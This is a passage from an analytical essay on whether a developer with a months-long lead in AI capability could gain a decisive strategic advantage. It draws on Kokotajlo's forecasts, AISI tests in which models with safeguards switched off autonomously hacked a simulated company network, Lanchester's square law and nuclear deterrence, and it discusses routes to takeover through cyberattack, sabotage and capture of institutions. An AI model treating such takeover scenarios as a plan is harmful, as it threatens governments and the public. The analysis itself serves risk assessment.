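These comparisons are rough. Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-5.5 runs from 156.4 to 161.5, so a two-point lead would be hard to detect. If the best algorithms help only in large training runs, a leader short of chips would gain fewer points than the table shows. But a leader may also have more training compute, and three times as much adds another 7 points.

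The size of a six-month lead also depends on the scale used to measure it. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes an estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) that the length of hacking task AI completes with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, a leader six months ahead can do tasks 2.4 times as long as the follower can, compared with 1.7 times at AISI's previous estimate of a doubling every eight months. On Epoch AI's trend, six months corresponds to 7 points, or 2.9 times the effective compute.

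These ratios don't measure the odds of winning. A model with four times the efficiency would gain nothing at noughts and crosses, because any competent player can force a draw, but it might win nearly every game of Go. Chess players estimate their odds with Elo ratings, which are calculated from the results of past games. A player rated 400 points above another scores about 91% of the available points on average. Nobody has enough results to rate AI systems this way at war, sabotage or taking over a government.

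### Kokotajlo's argument

In 2019 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even if AI progress was gradual and many organisations shared in it. He began with the forecast that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast, which others had used to argue the opposite.

Kokotajlo then imagined rating countries at war as chess players are rated. Several times in the past 300 years, he claimed, the strongest country would have rated at least 400 points above the entire world of 30 years earlier. For example, the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, after navies introduced iron-hulled steamships. So a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered them. If technology moves 10 to 100 times as fast, 30 years of progress takes four months to three years, and technology companies often have leads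 of that length. Kokotajlo did not expect spying and leaks to speed up by the same factor, because people would still do them. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States. He gave at least a 30% chance that a single project would become able to take over the world.

One weakness is that military strength depends on the economy that supplies it. If the German army of 1939 had been sent back to 1910, it would soon have run out of fuel and spare parts, which the economy of 1910 could not supply. An AI developer likewise depends on other firms for chips and electricity, and would still depend on them even if its software were years ahead.

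In a later review, Kokotajlo explained a more serious mistake that he had found himself, which was to confuse a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a project has ten ideas that nobody else knows, and the world produces ten a year. The project is a year ahead. If the world speeds up to 100 ideas a year, the same ten ideas put the project only about five weeks ahead, and it would need 100 to stay a year ahead. He gave the analogy of two identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but they remain three seconds apart. If most of the acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars at once, the gap in seconds shrinks.

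In his analogy the wind is public research, so the correction matters less when the leader's own AI produces the speed-up and the leader keeps it private. In the earlier example, one developer spends six months at its speed ceiling before the other automates. With a ceiling of 5.7 times the old pace, the leader does research that would have taken almost three years at the old pace, while the follower does half a year's worth. That puts the leader 2.4 years ahead, measured at the old pace. With a ceiling of 32 times, it ends up 15.5 years ahead. Both leads are shorter than Kokotajlo's 30 years, although a year of AI research may well bring more change than a year of the Industrial Revolution did.

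Kokotajlo still thought that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years could be decisive, and that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research when the acceleration began would probably have a large enough lead. He imagined the company gaining control of a government through AI-assisted lobbying and activism, perhaps with some illegal help, rather than fighting a national army.

Wars between close rivals give less support to the idea that a better weapon is enough to win. In 1866 Prussian infantry had breech-loading rifles that fired several times as fast as the Austrians' muzzle-loaders, and Prussia won the war in seven weeks. That same year, France adopted a rifle with about twice the range of the Prussian one, but it still lost to Prussia in 1870–71 because Prussia had better artillery and mobilised faster.

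### Thresholds

A small lead is most dangerous when a little more capability turns failure into success. Consider an attack on a computer network that takes 50 steps, all of which must work. An AI system that fails at 10% of steps completes the attack 0.5% of the time. If it fails at 1% of steps, it succeeds 61% of the time, and at 0.1%, 95%. The first tenfold reduction in errors raises the success rate by about 60 percentage points, and the second by about 35. Cunningham and colleagues raise the possibility that small gaps in technical skill could produce large gaps in power, and this is one way that could happen.

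AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports a jump of this kind on Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network AISI has built. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network's designers modelled likely threats, had the security design reviewed and did not deliberately leave a way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. Both Astra models broke in on every completed run without human help, using routes AISI had not intended. The fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

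The gap in general capability between Sol and GPT-6 Astra was probably modest. OpenAI released Sol in July 2026, and Epoch AI scored it at 161. By late September, when OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra, a frontier model on the index's trend line would have scored about 166. Five points correspond to a ratio of 2.2. If Astra was near the trend line, its lead over Sol was no larger than several of the peaks calculated earlier, yet Astra always succeeded and Sol never did.

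The test conditions favoured the attacker. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. A real company might have noticed the intruder within five hours. The test also compared the models on only one skill, and OpenAI may have improved Astra's hacking more than its general ability.

Crossing a threshold first also gives the leader little protection once others cross it. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's earlier and weaker test network. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, matched Mythos Preview's hacking results. AISI concluded that the new skills were a by-product of general gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding. If so, any developer close behind in general capability will soon acquire them too.

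### Quality against numbers

A leader with better systems may face rivals that have more of them. The best-known model of this trade-off is the square law that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War. Suppose the leader has m drones and the follower has n. Each of the leader's drones destroys enemy drones at a rate a, and each of the follower's at a rate b:

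dm/dt = −b·n

dn/dt = −a·m

It follows that a·m² − b·n² stays constant throughout the battle, because both terms fall at the same speed, 2abmn. The side with the larger term still has drones when the other has none. If q is the leader's advantage in quality, a/b, the leader wins when

q > (n/m)²

A quality ratio of q therefore makes up for being outnumbered by a factor of √q. The leader can beat twice as many drones when q is 4, about five times as many when q is 27, and ten times as many when q is 100. With 1,000 drones and a q of 9, it would defeat 2,000 enemy drones and have 745 left.

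The law also implies that followers are harder to beat when they fight together. Suppose three followers each have as many drones as the leader. The leader needs a q above 9 to beat them together, but only above 3 if it can fight them one at a time.

However, a gap ratio in algorithmic efficiency is not a value of q. With four times the efficiency, a leader might run four times as many equally good AI systems on the same chips. In the square law, that fourfold advantage in numbers makes up for a 16-fold disadvantage in quality. The leader might instead use the efficiency to train a smarter system, but nobody can calculate in advance how that would affect the battle. The number of drones also depends on factories, which better algorithms do not multiply.

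The model fits hacking especially badly. Lanchester assumed that both sides wear each other down and that every unit can fire at every enemy. An attacker who finds one unguarded way into a network needs only one copy of its AI to use it, and a thousand copies achieve nothing if the defender has closed every hole they can find. The model has a mixed record even for ordinary battles. In 1954, J. H. Engel fitted it closely to the battle of Iwo Jima, but studies of many battles have generally found a poor fit. It also leaves out reinforcements, surrender and the possibility that the losing side has nuclear weapons.

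### Nuclear retaliation

The American economy is roughly a thousand times the size of North Korea's, but North Korea's estimated 50 nuclear warheads still give the United States a strong reason not to attack. To deter an attack, a follower needs only a few weapons that would survive a first strike, so even a very large gap ratio may not let the leader pass the military test.

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, in a 2017 article in *International Security*, estimated that an American submarine-launched warhead had an 80% chance of destroying a hardened missile silo, up from 9% in 1985. Suppose a follower has 100 silos and the leader fires two such warheads at each. If the shots are independent, each silo has a 4% chance of surviving. On average four survive, and the chance that none does is under 2%. A missile defence that stopped 90% of the surviving missiles would still leave a one-in-three chance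 that at least one got through, even if each silo held only one missile with one warhead. To be 99% sure of destroying all 100 silos in the first strike, the leader would need a 99.99% success rate against each.

AI could improve these odds, above all by finding submarines and mobile launchers. Lieber and Press argued that better sensors and accuracy were already making nuclear forces easier to destroy. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, writing in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025, doubted that AI would soon make a disarming strike possible, because such a strike would have to work almost perfectly against several kinds of weapon at once. Edward Geist's 2023 book *Deterrence under Uncertainty* adds that AI can also help the side hiding its weapons, by designing decoys and feeding false signals to enemy sensors. If hiding a launcher is easier than finding it, the follower can do this with weaker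 AI than the leader's.

A leader would also have to trust a plan it could never rehearse. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, but with 95% confidence that rules out only failure rates above 22%. That is good enough for a criminal, who can try another company, but nowhere near good enough for an attack on a nuclear command system, where one failure could kill millions of people.

The threat of nuclear retaliation deters conquest far better than it deters economic and political routes to a decisive lead. A government is unlikely to start a nuclear war over lost export markets or a rival's slow purchase of the world's chip supply.

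### Defenders and alliances

Better AI helps defend networks as well as attack them. According to The Decoder, AISI treats the lag between the best closed models and open-weight ones as time to prepare, because defenders with access to the strongest models can act before everyone else has the same capabilities. The leader's advantage then makes the world safer, provided the leader shares its model with defenders. A hostile leader would keep its model to itself, and followers would have to find their own weaknesses with worse tools. Followers do have the advantage of being able to read their own source code, test their systems freely and disconnect the most important ones. But they have to close every hole the leader might find, including those in old equipment that nobody maintains.

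In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. A discovery of this kind might once have been decisive. Secret code-breaking is valuable because the victim doesn't know to change the code. But neither company had a monopoly on this discovery, which suggests that the two leading developers are close in this field.

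The episode may have given the United States a temporary lead over other countries, even though neither company has such a lead over the other. Both companies are American, and they told the US government first, without publishing the methods or naming the algorithms. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses do not affect newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. Rivals that switch to those standards would lose much less to a leader that could exploit the old ones, though the leader might still be able to read messages it intercepted before the switch.

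Followers can also combine their research. Suppose the leader has three times the experimental compute of each of four followers. With σ below 1, it would eventually lead each of them by a factor of 3 if r, the return to research, is 1, and by a factor of 27 if r is 3. If the four pooled their chips and shared every result, they would have a third more experimental compute than the leader and would eventually overtake it, leading by a factor of 1.3 if r is 1 and 2.4 if r is 3.

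Kokotajlo doubted that such alliances would form easily. The allies would have to keep secrets across many organisations, because the leader could use anything they published. The second- to tenth-strongest countries also seldom unite against the strongest. He expected two or three blocs of similar strength instead. That would still stop one developer from dominating, but the followers would have to merge their research before the leader used its advantage, and in the six-month example they would have little time.

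### Long enough to use

A lead that peaks and then shrinks could still be decisive if the leader used it in time. The table shows how long the gap ratio stays above a given level in the six-month example, where r is 1, the developers have equal chips, and the leader reaches its ceiling immediately.

| Speed ceiling | Time above a ratio of 2 | Time above 4 | Time above 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | never | never | never |
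| 5.7 | 5 months | never | never |
| 32 | 11 months | 6 months | 7 weeks |

These periods are long enough for a cyberattack if breaking into a network takes hours or days. Preparing an attack on a whole country would take longer, since the leader would have to get into many systems and keep its access secret until it had enough of them. The follower would also start repairing the damage at once. An attack that shut down the follower's power grid for a week would be a disaster for its people, but would not by itself give the leader control of the country.

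These leads are too short for the leader to build and test anything from scratch, such as a new fighter aircraft. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet test of August 1949, but for much of that period it had very few, with only 13 in mid-1947.

Automated factories could change this. Suppose each side's stock of robot-built weapons doubles every year, about as fast as Forethought expects physical capital to grow soon after AI can do all human work. A leader that starts six months early then always has 1.4 times as many weapons as the follower. By the square law, the follower would need weapons more than twice as good to win. If the stock doubled every month, the same six months would give the leader 64 times as many weapons. Whether a short lead is decisive in a conventional war may therefore depend more on how fast factories can multiply than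 on how fast software improves.

Rivals also have time to react. Gan studies two countries that have agreed to pause AI development and asks how long each would have to respond if the other secretly resumed. If the follower cheats, the leader has roughly as long as the follower needs to catch up, minus the time it takes to implement a response. In Gan's example, the follower would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months if it cheated two years later, because chips keep accumulating while the models don't improve. For a cheating leader, Gan assumes in one variant that 12 months of progress at full speed would be decisive. No evidence supports 12 months over 6 or 24, and the lead needed would differ between a cyberattack and an arms build-up.

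A political takeover may need the least time of all. Cunningham and colleagues warn that rapid technological change could give political elites a temporary surge of power, which they could use to capture institutions. The relevant gap is between the people who control the best AI and the courts, legislatures and agencies meant to restrain them. A rival developer that catches up closes that gap only if those institutions can use its models and learn to do so quickly. A developer with a small lead over its rivals could still have a very large lead over a government that takes years to buy new software.

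The leader could also use its peak advantage to prolong it. The ratio falls in the example only because the follower automates its research after six months. If the leader sabotaged the follower's data centres or bought up the chips it needed, the follower might not automate at all, and the ratio would keep rising toward 5.7 or 32, depending on the ceiling. Followers can foresee this and strike first. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a state would sabotage a rival's AI project if it expected the project to lead to domination. Data centres are much easier to find than submarines, so a leader may be most vulnerable just before it gains a decisive advantage.
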